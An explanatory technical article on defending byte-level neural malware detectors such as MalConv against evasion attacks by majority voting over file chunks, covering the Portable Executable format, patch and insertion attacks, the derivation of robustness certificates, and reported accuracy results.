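# Certified robustness of byte-level malware detectors by voting over chunks

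## Windows executables, byte-level detectors and what a certificate promises

A malware detector decides whether a program is malicious or benign. Dynamic detectors run the program in a closed environment and record what it does, while static detectors inspect the file without running it. One family of static detectors, dating from 2017, feeds the file's raw bytes to a neural network, which learns from training alone which byte patterns count as evidence. Well-documented attacks on these byte-level detectors overwrite bytes that a malicious program never uses, or add bytes that it never reads, so that the detector labels the file benign even though it still does its damage.

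Chunk voting is a defence against this kind of evasion. The detector cuts the file into separate runs of bytes (chunks), classifies each chunk alone and takes the majority label. A change confined to a few chunks can flip only a few votes. If the majority is large enough, one can prove that no change of a stated kind and size will alter the verdict on that file. Researchers call this proof a certificate. Saha, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *DRSM*, brought the idea from image recognition to Windows programs. Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, built a similar detector, apparently without knowing of the first, and extended the proof to bytes that an attacker inserts.

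### The layout of a Windows executable

Windows programs use the Portable Executable format, usually with the file ending .exe or .dll. *Adversarial EXEmples* (Demetrio, Coull and colleagues, 2020) describes the parts of the format in order. The file opens with a header and a few instructions for the MS-DOS operating system, left over from the 1980s. If the program is run on MS-DOS, these instructions print a message that it cannot run there. Modern Windows needs only a two-letter signature and a pointer to the real header from this part. The real header records, among other things, the type of processor the program needs, the total size of the headers, and where to find structures such as the list of functions the program uses from other files. Next comes a section table, which gives each section's name, its offset in the file, the address at which Windows should place it in memory, and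 whether the program may read, write or execute it.

By convention, the .text section holds the program's code, .data and .rdata hold its data, and .rsrc holds resources such as icons. Any bytes after the last section form the overlay. No entry in the section table refers to the overlay, but some legitimate programs, such as self-extracting installers, keep data there.

Every section must start at a multiple of FileAlignment, a value stored in the header. According to Microsoft's reference for this part of the header, the value should be a power of two between 512 and 64K, with 512 as the default. Microsoft's *PEHeaderBuilder.FileAlignment Property*, which documents a .NET tool for writing such headers, gives the same range and default. Microsoft's reference for section headers specifies that a section's size on disk must also be a multiple of this value. In practice the value is usually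 512, but this is not a safe assumption. Microsoft's */FILEALIGN (Align sections in files)* notes that the company's linker, the tool that assembles the finished file, uses no fixed alignment by default.

Under this rule, a section with 1,300 bytes of content takes up 1,536 bytes on disk at an alignment of 512. The last 236 bytes, called slack space, are filler, normally zeros. At an alignment of 4,096, the same section would have 2,796 bytes of slack space. The bytes in slack space, the overlay and most of the MS-DOS part can usually take any value without affecting what the program does.

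### How MalConv turns bytes into a score

*Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017) introduced MalConv, the network that most work on byte-level detection attacks or defends. Saha and colleagues use MalConv as their base classifier, which labels a single chunk, and Gibert and colleagues use it as one of three base classifiers.

MalConv uses only the first 2 MB of a file and fills shorter files up to that length with a special padding symbol. There are therefore 257 possible symbols, the 256 byte values and the padding symbol. An embedding layer, which is a table whose entries the network learns in training, replaces each symbol with a list of eight numbers. The network then processes these lists in non-overlapping windows of 500 bytes, about 4,200 of them in a full-length file.

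Each of 128 filters examines every window. For window j, filter k computes two weighted sums of the embedded bytes, u and v, and multiplies them after passing each through a simple function:

a(j,k) = ReLU(u(j,k)) × σ(v(j,k))

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The second factor thus works as a gate that lets the first through or holds it back, which is why the literature speaks of a gated convolution. For each filter the network now keeps only the highest value found anywhere in the file:

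h(k) = max over all j of a(j,k)

This global maximum reduces up to two million bytes to 128 numbers. A final layer combines them into a probability that the file is malicious, and the file is classified as malicious if that probability is above 0.5. Raff and colleagues trained the network on two million files and reached accuracies of 94.0% and 90.9% on two test sets from different sources, with malicious and benign files weighted equally.

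They chose the maximum because the contents of an executable can be in almost any order, as long as the header points to the right places, so a telltale pattern should count wherever it appears. Strictly, this holds only for shifts by multiples of 500 bytes, since any other shift splits the bytes differently among the windows.

This procedure does not distinguish bytes that run from bytes that do not. Raff and colleagues checked which regions supplied the maxima in 224 test files and found that 58% to 61% of the maxima lay in the header, which contains no program code. Only 13% to 15% lay in .text and CODE, the two sections that conventionally hold code. *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2019) goes further and concludes that the network focuses on the wrong byte sequences. That seems a little strong as a general claim, since headers carry real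 information about a program, but it fairly describes the security problem.

A made-up calculation shows how the problem arises. Suppose the last layer is a simple weighted sum, and a malicious file reaches a sum of +2, which the sigmoid turns into an 88% probability of malware. One filter responds to a pattern typical of benign software and has a weight of −2. Its highest value in the file is 0.3, so it contributes −0.6. Now someone adds a window at the end of the file on which this filter reaches 1.8. Its contribution becomes −3.6, so the sum falls to −1 and the probability to 27%. The malicious code is unchanged, and the filters that respond to it return the same values as before. Demetrio and colleagues, following earlier work, write that the location of the added bytes does not matter as long as the network's response to them overwhelms its response to the real content.

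A natural way to try to stop this is to judge pieces of the file separately. Raff and colleagues had already tried something similar to save memory. They trained networks on regions of 500 to 10,000 bytes, giving each region the label of the whole file. The networks fitted the training data well but scored only 65% to 80% on new files, and averaging the outputs over several regions of a file did not help. Raff and colleagues argued that most of a malicious file consists of ordinary code that any program might contain, so the label is wrong, or at least uninformative, for most regions. They also pointed to benign programs into which someone has inserted malicious code, where most of the file ought to look harmless. Chunk-voting defences use this design again because it allows a proof of robustness, and they face the same difficulty.

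### Patch, append and injection attacks

For a detector that reads a file in pieces, the important property of an attack is whether, and how far, it moves the bytes that the attacker leaves unchanged. For example, a 10,240-byte file might have 1,024 bytes of headers, a 5,120-byte code section and a 4,096-byte data section.

In a patch attack, the attacker overwrites a contiguous run of existing bytes. If the last 300 bytes of the code section are slack space and the attacker overwrites them, the file stays the same length and the other 9,940 bytes keep their values and positions.

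In an append attack, the attacker adds bytes after the end of the existing content. If that content is 10,240 bytes long, a 1,000-byte payload occupies positions 10,240 to 11,239 (counting from zero), and the original bytes keep their values and positions.

An injection attack adds bytes inside the file. If 1,024 new bytes go between the headers and the code section, all 9,216 bytes of the two sections move 1,024 places toward the end of the file. Their values stay the same, but almost every fixed window of the file now holds different content. Each section must start at a multiple of FileAlignment, so it can only shift by a multiple of that value. Some header bytes normally change as well, because the section table must record the new offsets. An injection near the end of the file moves fewer bytes. For example, adding a new section after the last existing one moves only the overlay, if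 there is one.

Gibert and colleagues call both append and injection attacks "insertion attacks", and some papers call the append attack a padding attack. Saha and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the network completely and can modify or add bytes in one contiguous portion of the file.

### Why limits from image recognition do not fit

Much of the theory of robust classification was developed for images, where the usual attacker may change every pixel but only by a small amount. A bound such as |x′(i) − x(i)| ≤ ε for every pixel i is meant to keep the change too small for a person to notice, but hardly any of this carries over to programs.

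The size of a change to a byte has no useful meaning. Raff and colleagues introduced the embedding layer because byte values that are numerically close need not be close in function. In the machine code of ordinary PC processors, the byte 116 can begin an instruction that jumps if two values are equal, and 117 one that jumps if they are unequal, so the smallest possible change can reverse the program's decision. A small change to every byte would wreck the program, and Saha and colleagues note that even one random byte change can alter a program's behaviour or stop it from running.

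An attacker also has no reason to make changes hard to see. Gibert, Zizzo and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Robust Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based Malware Detectors* that an altered malicious file has to keep its function but need not resemble the original. Adding bytes also makes the two files different lengths, so the subtraction in the bound is undefined.

The attacker is limited by the amount of space available in the file. Some places tolerate arbitrary values, and others can be made to if the file is lengthened. It is therefore natural to measure an attack by the number of bytes the attacker controls, called the payload size p, and to specify where those bytes may go without restricting their values. The closest image attack is a sticker on a stop sign, which can change anything within a small region but leaves the rest of the image untouched.

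### Certificates and two kinds of accuracy

Let g be a detector, x a file, and A(x) the set of all files that a fixed class of changes can produce from x. One such class is overwriting any p consecutive bytes with any values. A certificate for x is a proof that g(x′) = g(x) for every x′ in A(x).

Nobody could establish this by trying the files one at a time, because a 1,000-byte patch can take 256^1000 forms (about 10^2408) at each position in the file. The proof has to come from the way g is built. A(x) also contains many files that would no longer run and so are of no use to an attacker. Including them makes certificates harder to obtain than they need to be, but it means the defender doesn't have to analyze what the program does, which would be prone to error.

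A certificate guarantees only that a verdict is stable, so a wrong verdict can have one too. Certified accuracy is the share of test files that the detector both classifies correctly and has a certificate for at the given attack size. Researchers measure adversarial accuracy by running one particular attack on the test files and reporting the share that the detector still classifies correctly.

Suppose that ten malicious files make up the test set and that the attack is a patch of up to 1,000 bytes. The detector recognises nine of the ten, and six of those nine carry certificates at this size. Certified accuracy is 60%. Someone now runs a patch attack and finds evading versions of two of the three files that are recognised but not certified. Seven files remain correctly classified, for an adversarial accuracy of 70%. A more skilful attacker might defeat the third as well and bring the figure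 down to 60%. There it stops, because to reach 50% the attacker would need an evading version of a certified file, and the proof excludes one. The tenth file was misclassified from the start and can only push adversarial accuracy up, if the patch happens to make the detector recognise it. So for every attack inside the class,

certified accuracy ≤ adversarial accuracy.

The 60% figure guarantees nothing about a patch of 1,200 bytes, two separate patches, or an injection, because all three fall outside the class in this example.

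Adversarial accuracy can overstate a detector's robustness because it depends on how hard the attacker searched. Gibert and colleagues, whose attacks could take several hours per file, limited the search to 50 steps and the test to 500 malicious files. Certified accuracy can understate robustness, since a missing certificate means only that the method could not rule out an evading file, not that one exists. A narrow gap between the two therefore leaves little uncertainty. In one of the group's experiments, which split a 10,000-byte payload between slack space and the end of the file, certified accuracy was 95.4% and adversarial accuracy 95.8%, a difference of two files in 500.

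### The image defence behind the method

The technique goes back to Levine and Feizi (2020), *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, which responded to weaknesses in earlier defences against image patches. A new attack had just cut the accuracy of the best practical defence to 14% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Chiang and colleagues had developed a certified defence, but it did not scale to images as large as ImageNet's.

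Levine and Feizi built on randomized smoothing, in which a network classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and the most frequent answer becomes the prediction. An earlier version for attacks on scattered pixels showed the network a small random selection of pixels and blanked out the rest. On small images of handwritten digits, it worked best with 45 of the 784 pixels. There are about 4 × 10^73 such selections, so the vote has to be estimated from a sample, and the certificate holds with high confidence but not certainty. Randomized methods for malware, which delete or blank out random bytes, have the same limitation.

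A patch, however, is a connected region, so Levine and Feizi kept the visible pixels connected too. They gave the network a single square block or vertical band and blanked out everything else. Connected pixels are less likely to overlap the patch. On an 8 by 8 pixel image with a 3 by 3 patch, four pixels chosen at random include an attacked one with probability 0.46, whereas a 2 by 2 block does so with probability 0.25. There are also few enough views for the network to classify all of them. An image w pixels wide has w possible bands, if bands at the edge wrap around. The vote count therefore has no sampling error and the certificate is deterministic, which is why the paper's title includes "(de)randomized".

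A patch m pixels wide touches at most m + s − 1 bands of width s. Each band it touches can switch its vote from the right class to a wrong one, which narrows the lead by two votes. If the winning class leads every other by at least 2(m + s − 1) votes, plus one if a tie would go against it, no patch of that size can change the outcome. On an image 32 pixels wide, a patch of width 5 touches at most 8 bands of width 4. A vote of 25 to 7 is safe because the patch can reduce it only to 17 to 15, but a vote of 23 to 9 could become 15 to 17.

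On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the method certified 57.6% of images against patches of 5 by 5 pixels and classified 83.8% correctly without an attack. The figures for Chiang and colleagues' defence were 30.3% and 47.8%. On ImageNet, with patches of 42 by 42 pixels, certified accuracy was only 13.9%. The broken practical defence retained about the same accuracy under attack, but no future patch of that size can lower the certified figure. This guarantee came with lower ordinary accuracy, 44.6% against roughly 71%.

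Levine and Feizi use "exact" to describe how their certificate counts votes. The bound itself can be tightened, and they mention later work that does so. *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) reports that Smoothed ViT, which uses the same voting scheme with a newer type of network, achieves better certified results with less computation. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) still criticizes the loss of ordinary accuracy, the slow computation, and guarantees that depend on assumptions about the patch's size and placement. The complaint about placement is only partly fair, because the theorem allows the patch to lie anywhere, although it does assume a single patch of known maximum size.

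Levine and Feizi's theorems also assume that an attack leaves everything outside the altered region in place. This is a natural assumption for images, since a sticker covers some pixels without moving the others. Inserting bytes into a program shifts all the bytes after the insertion point, and the theorems do not cover that case.

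## How a detector votes chunk by chunk

Applying the voting scheme to programs requires a network that can label a short run of bytes. The usual malware collections record whether a whole file is malicious but not which of its bytes are, so to train the network, both research groups give every chunk the label of the file it comes from.

### Training on one random chunk per file

Gibert and colleagues train a single network for all chunks. For each file, the training program picks a random starting position and cuts out the next z bytes. The network labels this chunk using only those bytes. The program compares the network's label with the label of the whole file and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error. It picks a new random chunk from each file on every pass through the training set.

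Training chunks start at random positions, not only at multiples of z. This suits executables, because the same code may sit at byte 5,000 of one file and byte 70,300 of another. Each file supplies one chunk per pass, whatever its length. A 512-byte chunk covers a twentieth of a 10,240-byte file but only 1/2,048 of a 1 MB file, so even after many passes the network has trained on only a small part of each large program.

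Levine and Feizi blanked out the hidden part of an image without changing the image's size, whereas Gibert and colleagues delete the hidden part of the file. The input is then only z bytes long, so training needs much less computing power. They contrast this with the original MalConv, whose training on inputs of up to 2 MB occupied all eight GPUs of an expensive server.

### Counting votes and resolving ties

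To classify a file of L bytes, the detector cuts it into consecutive chunks from byte zero. Chunk 0 holds bytes 0 to z − 1, chunk 1 holds bytes z to 2z − 1, and so on. The number of chunks is

N = ⌈L/z⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. If the last chunk is too short, the detector fills it up to z bytes. The base classifier f then labels each chunk x(i) separately. Write f_m(x(i)) = 1 if the label is malicious and 0 otherwise, and f_b(x(i)) = 1 if it is benign and 0 otherwise. The vote counts are

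n_m(x) = f_m(x(0)) + f_m(x(1)) + … + f_m(x(N−1))

n_b(x) = f_b(x(0)) + f_b(x(1)) + … + f_b(x(N−1))

and the verdict is

g(x) = malicious if n_m(x) ≥ n_b(x), and benign otherwise.

A file of 11,000 bytes gives 22 chunks of 512 bytes, the last with 248 bytes of content. If 13 chunks are labeled malicious and 9 benign, the vote margin is 4 and the verdict is malicious. An 11 to 11 tie would also count as malicious. Saha and colleagues resolve ties the same way. Ties cannot occur when the number of chunks is odd. The tie rule matters most for files with few chunks. In a two-chunk file, a single malicious vote is enough for a malicious verdict.

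Gibert and colleagues also use n_m(x)/N, here 13/22 or 0.59, as an estimate of the probability that the file is malicious. This ratio would be safer to treat only as a share of votes, since nothing in the training procedure makes it match the actual frequency of malware among files with that score.

The detector is robust because each chunk gets at most one vote. A single added window can dominate MalConv's score, but a chunk filled with bytes chosen to look as benign as possible adds only one benign vote.

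### A fixed number of chunks or a fixed chunk size

DRSM, the detector of Saha and colleagues, appeared as a preprint in 2023 and at the ICLR conference in 2024. It keeps MalConv's 2 MB input size, pads shorter files with zeros, and divides the 2 MB into n equal chunks, where n is 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 or 24. DRSM-8, for example, has eight chunks of 256 KB each.

DRSM also seems to use a separate network for each position. The paper describes training a base classifier for each chunk, and the training program that Saha and colleagues published takes the chunk's position as a setting. DRSM-24 would then consist of 24 MalConv networks, the first trained on headers and whatever follows them in the first 85 KB.

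Gibert, Zizzo and Le (2023) fixed the chunk size instead in *Certified robustness of static deep learning-based malware detectors*, a workshop paper that covered patch and append attacks. The 2024 extension tests chunks of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 bytes and also covers the padding of headers and sections. With a fixed chunk size, the number of chunks grows with the file. At z = 512, a 10,000-byte file has 20 chunks and a 1 MB file has 2,048. At z = 4,096, the same files have 3 and 256.

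A later comparison in *ByteShield* (Gibert and Manya, 2025) instead divides every file into 5, 10, 20 or 50 chunks, so the chunk size depends on the file's length. This avoids chunks made up entirely of padding, but adding bytes to the end of a file changes the chunk size and so moves nearly every chunk boundary.

### Padding chunks in short files

A short file doesn't fill DRSM's fixed-size input. In DRSM-24, a 300 KB program fills the first three chunks and part of the fourth, and the other twenty contain only zeros. If those twenty chunks voted, they could easily outvote the four that contain the program.

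In the conference version's discussion of limitations, Saha and colleagues write that the padding carries no useful information, that the model mostly classifies it at random, and that DRSM "does not take them into consideration". This probably means that the vote leaves out chunks consisting only of padding, although it could also mean that the design makes no special provision for them.

A trained network gives the same output for the same input, so the network for position 20 must give every all-zero chunk the same label. "At random" therefore cannot mean that the label varies from file to file. The label is arbitrary because all-zero chunks come from both malicious and benign files. If training includes these chunks, the network's output for them should settle near the proportion of malware among short files, and a small imbalance determines whether it falls above or below 0.5.

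DRSM-4's 98% accuracy also suggests that padding does not vote. In BODMAS, the collection that Gibert and colleagues use, 57% of files are no larger than 1 MB and so would fill at most two of DRSM-4's four chunks. If the files in Saha and colleagues' test set are roughly similar in size, constant votes from padding would have decided or distorted many verdicts, and such high accuracy would be surprising.

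On this reading, a file under 512 KB has only one voting chunk in DRSM-4. The detector then amounts to an ordinary MalConv network that reads the whole file, with ordinary accuracy, and voting gives it no protection. Lee's Princeton senior thesis, *Extending Image-Based Techniques for Certifiably Robust Defense of Malware Classifiers* (2025), addresses this weakness with a modified version, DRSM2, which makes better use of the base classifiers on small files and achieves higher ordinary and certified accuracy than the original.

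### Less context and wrong labels

A network that receives one chunk has less information than a network that receives the whole file. It can't compare the section table with the sections it describes, or combine a suspicious function name in one place with unusual code in another. Saha and colleagues say accuracy falls with smaller chunks because each one is less likely to contain enough malicious features for a stable prediction. Gibert and Manya also attribute the drop to the limited information in each chunk.

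Voting also gives every chunk equal weight, so headers of a fixed size count for less in a larger file. In the 10,240-byte example file, the headers take up 1,024 bytes and account for two of the twenty votes at z = 512. In a 1 MB file with headers of the same size, they account for two of 2,048. In MalConv, by contrast, most of the maxima that Raff and colleagues traced came from the header. Saha and colleagues regard equal weights as a limitation because headers are generally more informative than data. Gibert and colleagues also see an advantage, because a network that never receives the whole file cannot rely on accidental features of the file's overall layout.

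The labels cause a separate difficulty. Suppose that a malicious program contains a chunk of a common software library, and that many benign programs contain exactly the same chunk. Training presents these bytes sometimes as malicious and sometimes as benign. With the usual loss function, cross-entropy, the best possible output for a chunk s is

q(s) = the share of training draws of s that come from malicious files.

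If 600 of 1,000 draws come from malware, the best output is 0.6 and the chunk votes malicious, even when it appears in a benign program. A malicious vote therefore means the chunk is more typical of malicious files than of benign ones in the training data, and the chunk itself may be harmless.

Voting can make up for many individual errors. If each of 21 chunks had a 70% chance of receiving the right label, and the errors were independent, the majority would be right 97% of the time. With three chunks, it would be right 78% of the time. Gibert and colleagues find that accuracy on single chunks is lower and that voting recovers much of the loss. But errors within one file are not independent. A benign program built mostly from a library that is common in malware will produce many wrong votes together, and adding chunks does little to correct them.

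It is unclear why these detectors work so much better than Raff and colleagues' networks for regions of a file. Those networks did well only on their training data, so they may have memorized particular regions. Drawing a new chunk on every pass makes memorization harder, which may explain the gap, but the data and training settings also differ.

### The test collections

Researchers can seldom share benign programs, which are usually under copyright, so Saha and colleagues built PACE, a dataset that gives download addresses and a fingerprint of each file instead. It covers 15,568 benign programs, about half of them from the software site SourceForge. The group collected these in August 2022, along with a similar number of malicious files from VirusShare, a malware repository. A second version from September 2023 has about 18,500 benign files.

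The networks started from a MalConv model trained on EMBER, a collection of 800,000 files from 2017. Saha and colleagues trained them further on 278,000 files from 2020 and on PACE, and tested them only on PACE files kept out of training. Including recent benign files in the training data made a considerable difference. A MalConv network trained without PACE scored 98.91% on test files from the 2020 collection but misclassified 12.22% of PACE's benign programs.

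Gibert and colleagues use the BODMAS dataset, which contains 57,293 malicious files from 581 families and 77,142 benign files, all from August 2019 to September 2020. They kept only files of up to 1 MB, partly to save computing time and partly to avoid truncating larger files. This left 37,742 malicious and 39,360 benign files, or about two thirds of the malware and half of the benign files. They trained on the oldest files and tested on the newest, which is closer to actual use than a random split, where a detector may train on files newer than those it has to classify.

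### Accuracy on unaltered files

Saha and colleagues report a steady decline in accuracy as the number of chunks rises:

| Detector | Chunk size | Accuracy on training files | Accuracy on test files |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | whole input | 99.73% | 98.61% |
| DRSM-4 | 512 KB | 99.49% | 98.18% |
| DRSM-8 | 256 KB | 99.67% | 97.79% |
| DRSM-12 | about 171 KB | 96.07% | 95.88% |
| DRSM-16 | 128 KB | 94.29% | 93.30% |
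| DRSM-20 | about 102 KB | 91.17% | 91.15% |
| DRSM-24 | about 85 KB | 90.22% | 90.24% |

DRSM-24 has an error rate of 9.76%, seven times MalConv's 1.39%. Its accuracy is just as low on the files it was trained on, so it is failing to fit the labels rather than failing to generalize. This is to be expected if many chunks lack the necessary information or carry misleading labels.

Gibert and colleagues' results look quite different. Besides MalConv, they test MalConvGCT, a later version with an additional network that summarizes the context of the whole input, and AvastConv, which has four convolutional layers and averages their responses where MalConv takes the maximum. Accuracy on the BODMAS test set was as follows:

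| Chunk size | MalConv | MalConvGCT | AvastConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| No voting | 96.96% | 96.71% | 98.69% |
| 512 bytes | 96.06% | 95.75% | 96.24% |
| 1,024 bytes | 92.90% | 96.46% | 96.05% |
| 2,048 bytes | 95.64% | 96.29% | 95.85% |
| 4,096 bytes | 96.23% | 93.26% | 95.10% |

Larger chunks don't consistently help. MalConv does worst at 1,024 bytes, MalConvGCT does worst at 4,096, and AvastConv declines slightly as the chunks grow. Some of these differences are probably chance variation between training runs. AvastConv's voting versions score about 87% on the validation set, nine points below their test results, so a difference of a point or two between settings is weak evidence that one is better.

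If lack of context were the main problem, DRSM-24 should lose less accuracy than Gibert and colleagues' detector, because its chunks are about 170 times as long as 512-byte chunks. Yet DRSM-24 loses more than eight points against undefended MalConv, and the other detector loses less than one. The number of votes may explain part of the difference. A 300 KB file has 600 chunks of 512 bytes but only four voting chunks in DRSM-24, if padding does not vote. If DRSM trains one network per position, the networks for later positions also have fewer files with real content to learn from. The collections of files also differ, so no firm conclusion is possible, but small chunks alone evidently don't have to ruin accuracy.

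Voting may have improved MalConv's detection of malware while making it flag more benign files. On the 500 malicious files that Gibert and colleagues set aside for attacks, undefended MalConv detected 94.2% and the voting version with 512-byte chunks detected 96.8%. If these files are typical, the voting version's lower overall accuracy must come from errors on benign files. Assuming that half of the test set is malicious, the share of benign files wrongly flagged would rise from about 0.3% to 4.7%. With only 500 files, either estimate could be off by a couple of points. An increase of this size would still be a serious problem in practice, because most files on most computers are benign.

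### Running time and maps of a file

Voting runs the base classifier many times, but each run processes only a small chunk, and the chunks together contain little more than the original file. On a CPU, Gibert and colleagues measured an average of 0.013 seconds per file for undefended MalConv and 0.054 seconds with voting at z = 512. Randomized deletion, which classifies 20 copies of the file with random bytes removed, took 0.27 seconds. On a GPU, the times were much closer, at 0.021, 0.024 and 0.028 seconds respectively.

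Voting slows the other networks more. MalConvGCT's time on the ordinary processor rose from 0.058 to 0.55 seconds and AvastConv's from 0.054 to 0.67, although randomized deletion took about twice as long as voting. The time deletion takes depends on how many bytes it removes. Gibert and colleagues give a deletion probability of 3%, whereas Gibert and Manya use 97% for the same method. The measured time for deletion is close to 20 times that of undefended MalConv, as expected if the copies keep almost all their bytes. Removing 97% of the bytes might make deletion considerably faster, unless the program pads the copies back to a fixed length.

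The separate chunk scores also help an analyst decide where to look in a suspicious program, which a single verdict cannot do. Gibert and colleagues turn the scores into a map of the file that highlights the chunks with the highest and lowest values. In their examples from two malware families, Autoinject and GandCrab, maps within a family resemble each other and differ from those of the other family.

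At z = 512, such a map can direct an analyst to a few hundred bytes, while a chunk of DRSM-24 covers 85 KB and narrows the search much less. Because of the labels, a high score only marks content typical of malicious files, which may be either the malicious code itself or a harmless library or icon that malware authors often reuse. The similarity of maps within a family fits either explanation. Measuring how often the highlighted chunks contain the harmful code would require comparing the maps with files in which analysts have already located it.

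## The guarantee against overwriting existing bytes

In 2023, Gibert and colleagues, in the workshop paper, and Saha and colleagues, for DRSM, proved essentially the same theorem about patch attacks. The proof follows Levine and Feizi's argument for images. It first bounds the number of chunks a patch can reach, then works out the most those chunks can change the vote.

### How many chunks a patch can reach

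Suppose a patch of p bytes starts at byte k, so that it covers bytes k to k + p − 1. Let r be the number of bytes between the start of the chunk that contains byte k and byte k itself. This number lies between 0 and z − 1. Counted from the start of that chunk, the last patched byte is at position r + p − 1, so the patch touches

⌊(r + p − 1)/z⌋ + 1 chunks,

where these brackets mean rounding down. Since r is at most z − 1, the fraction is always less than 1 + p/z. Rounded down, it therefore cannot exceed ⌈p/z⌉, and the patch touches at most

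Δ = ⌈p/z⌉ + 1

chunks, wherever it starts. The first term is the number of chunks the patch needs if it begins exactly on a chunk boundary. The extra one allows for a patch that begins partway through a chunk and spills over at the other end. With z = 512, a 600-byte patch starting at byte 0 touches two chunks. If it starts at byte 500, it covers the last 12 bytes of the first chunk, the whole of the second and 76 bytes of the third.

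Levine and Feizi used overlapping bands, and a program could be divided the same way, with one view starting at every byte. A 10,240-byte file would then need about 10,240 runs of the network instead of 20. A 1,500-byte patch would touch 19.6% of the overlapping views, compared with at most 20% of the separate chunks, so the extra runs would add almost nothing to the guarantee for a patch of this size. The difference is larger for very small patches.

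### From chunks to votes

The chunks that the patch does not touch contain the same bytes as before, so the base classifier gives them the same labels. The proof needs no other property of the base classifier. It holds for MalConv, for another architecture, or for DRSM's apparently separate networks for each position, even if the attacker knows every weight. But the proof assumes that one overwritten byte is enough to give a chunk whichever label the attacker wants, so a base classifier that is harder to fool does not get a stronger guarantee for that reason.

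Write M(x) = n_m(x) − n_b(x) for the vote margin of a malicious file. When a chunk switches from malicious to benign, n_m falls by one and n_b rises by one, so the margin falls by two. After a patch that touches at most Δ chunks, the altered file x′ satisfies

M(x′) ≥ M(x) − 2Δ.

Ties count as malicious, so the verdict survives as long as M(x′) is not negative. That gives the condition for a certificate:

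n_m(x) ≥ n_b(x) + 2Δ.

A benign verdict does not survive a tie. Benign votes must still outnumber malicious ones after the attack, which requires one vote more:

n_b(x) ≥ n_m(x) + 2Δ + 1.

Saha and colleagues first apply the stricter condition to both classes, then relax it for malware to match their tie rule. The extra vote required for a benign verdict makes a difference only when the number of chunks is even, because the margin and the number of chunks are either both odd or both even. With 21 chunks, the margin cannot be 8, so both verdicts need a margin of at least 9 to withstand Δ = 4. With 20 chunks, a malicious verdict needs at least 8 and a benign one at least 10, because the margin cannot be 9.

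Gibert and colleagues' written procedure for checking a file omits the extra vote that benign files need. Its heading limits it to malicious files, and it is correct for those. If applied to a benign file with a margin of exactly 2Δ, it would certify the file even though an attack might produce a tie and therefore a malicious verdict. Few attackers want a benign file classified as malicious, but certified accuracy on a mixed test set counts benign files too. The omission probably has little effect on the published percentages, since it matters only for benign files exactly on the threshold.

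The theorem also covers more than two classes, such as malware families. The leading family must lead each rival by at least 2Δ votes, or 2Δ + 1 if the tie rule favours the rival. Gibert and colleagues mention this extension, along with base classifiers that may abstain on a chunk, but did not implement it.

Checking a certificate requires no further runs of the network, because the detector has already counted the votes to reach its verdict and only has to compare the margin with 2Δ. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) also certifies by majority vote, but uses a Wilson score interval, a statistical estimate of a proportion from a sample. It lists the 2023 chunk-voting work as certified against patch and append attacks, but lists a 2024 chunk-based method, which selects its chunks more freely, as only empirically robust.

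### A file with twenty chunks

A malicious file of 10,240 bytes split into 512-byte chunks has N = 20 chunks. If the classifier labels 14 of them malicious and 6 benign, the vote margin is 8.

A 1,500-byte patch gives ⌈1,500/512⌉ = 3 and Δ = 4. The theorem requires a margin of 8, which the file has, so the file is certified. In the worst case, four malicious votes become benign and the vote ties at 10 to 10, which still gives a malicious verdict.

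A 2,000-byte patch gives ⌈2,000/512⌉ = 4 and Δ = 5. The theorem then requires a margin of 10 votes, but the margin here is 8, so there is no certificate. Changing five malicious votes would leave 9 malicious and 11 benign. A patch that does this may not exist, because it would have to overlap five consecutive chunks labeled malicious, change all five labels, and leave the program working.

The same calculation run backwards gives the largest patch that a malicious verdict can withstand:

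p_max = z × (⌊M/2⌋ − 1).

For this file, the largest certified patch is 512 × 3 = 1,536 bytes, or 15% of the file's length. A benign file with the votes reversed would have the same margin but would be certified only up to 1,024 bytes because of the tie rule. The limits change in steps of a whole chunk because every patch from 1,025 to 1,536 bytes has the same Δ. A patch of 1,537 bytes raises the required margin by two.

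### Several patches and scattered edits

If the attacker overwrites K separate runs of sizes p_1 to p_K, each run can reach its own set of chunks, and the limits add up:

Δ = (⌈p_1/z⌉ + 1) + (⌈p_2/z⌉ + 1) + … + (⌈p_K/z⌉ + 1).

The sum may count a chunk twice if two patches fall inside it, but this only makes the guarantee more cautious.

Splitting a patch makes it harder to certify against. In the file above, one patch of 1,400 bytes has Δ = 4 and the certificate holds. Two patches of 700 bytes have Δ = 3 + 3 = 6, which needs a margin of 12, more than the file has. The certificate covers two patches only if neither is longer than 512 bytes. It never covers three patches, even of one byte each, because the formula counts at least two chunks for every patch. This is too cautious, since three single bytes can change at most three chunks, which leaves a vote of at least 11 to 9.

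Changing five single bytes could in principle reverse the vote. If each byte lies in a different chunk labeled malicious and changes that label, the vote goes from 14 malicious and 6 benign to 9 malicious and 11 benign. The detector can withstand any rewriting of 1,536 consecutive bytes but has no guarantee against changes to five bytes spread through the file.

The gap grows with the size of the file. A 1 MB program has 2,048 chunks at z = 512. If all of them vote malicious, the certificate covers a contiguous patch of 523,776 bytes, just under half the file. Yet 1,025 one-byte edits, about a tenth of a percent of the file, could produce a benign verdict if each fell in a different chunk. Depending on the network, one byte may often be too little to change a chunk's label, but the theorem gives no guarantee once the edits reach that many chunks.

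So a figure such as "certified against 10% of the file" covers changes to 10% of the bytes only if they fall in a single contiguous run, or in a stated number of runs. In practice, this matters for attacks that rewrite machine instructions throughout the code, because their changes are small and widely scattered.

### Short files and large patches

Even the smallest patch has Δ = 2, so a malicious verdict needs a margin of at least 4 to be certified. A file with fewer than four chunks can't reach that margin even if every chunk votes malicious. A benign verdict needs at least five chunks.

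Gibert and colleagues give the example of a malicious 10,000-byte file, which has three chunks when z = 4,096. Even if all three vote malicious, a patch that crosses a chunk boundary touches two of them and can change both their votes, making the verdict benign by two votes to one. The formula therefore certifies nothing for this file, however accurate the network is.

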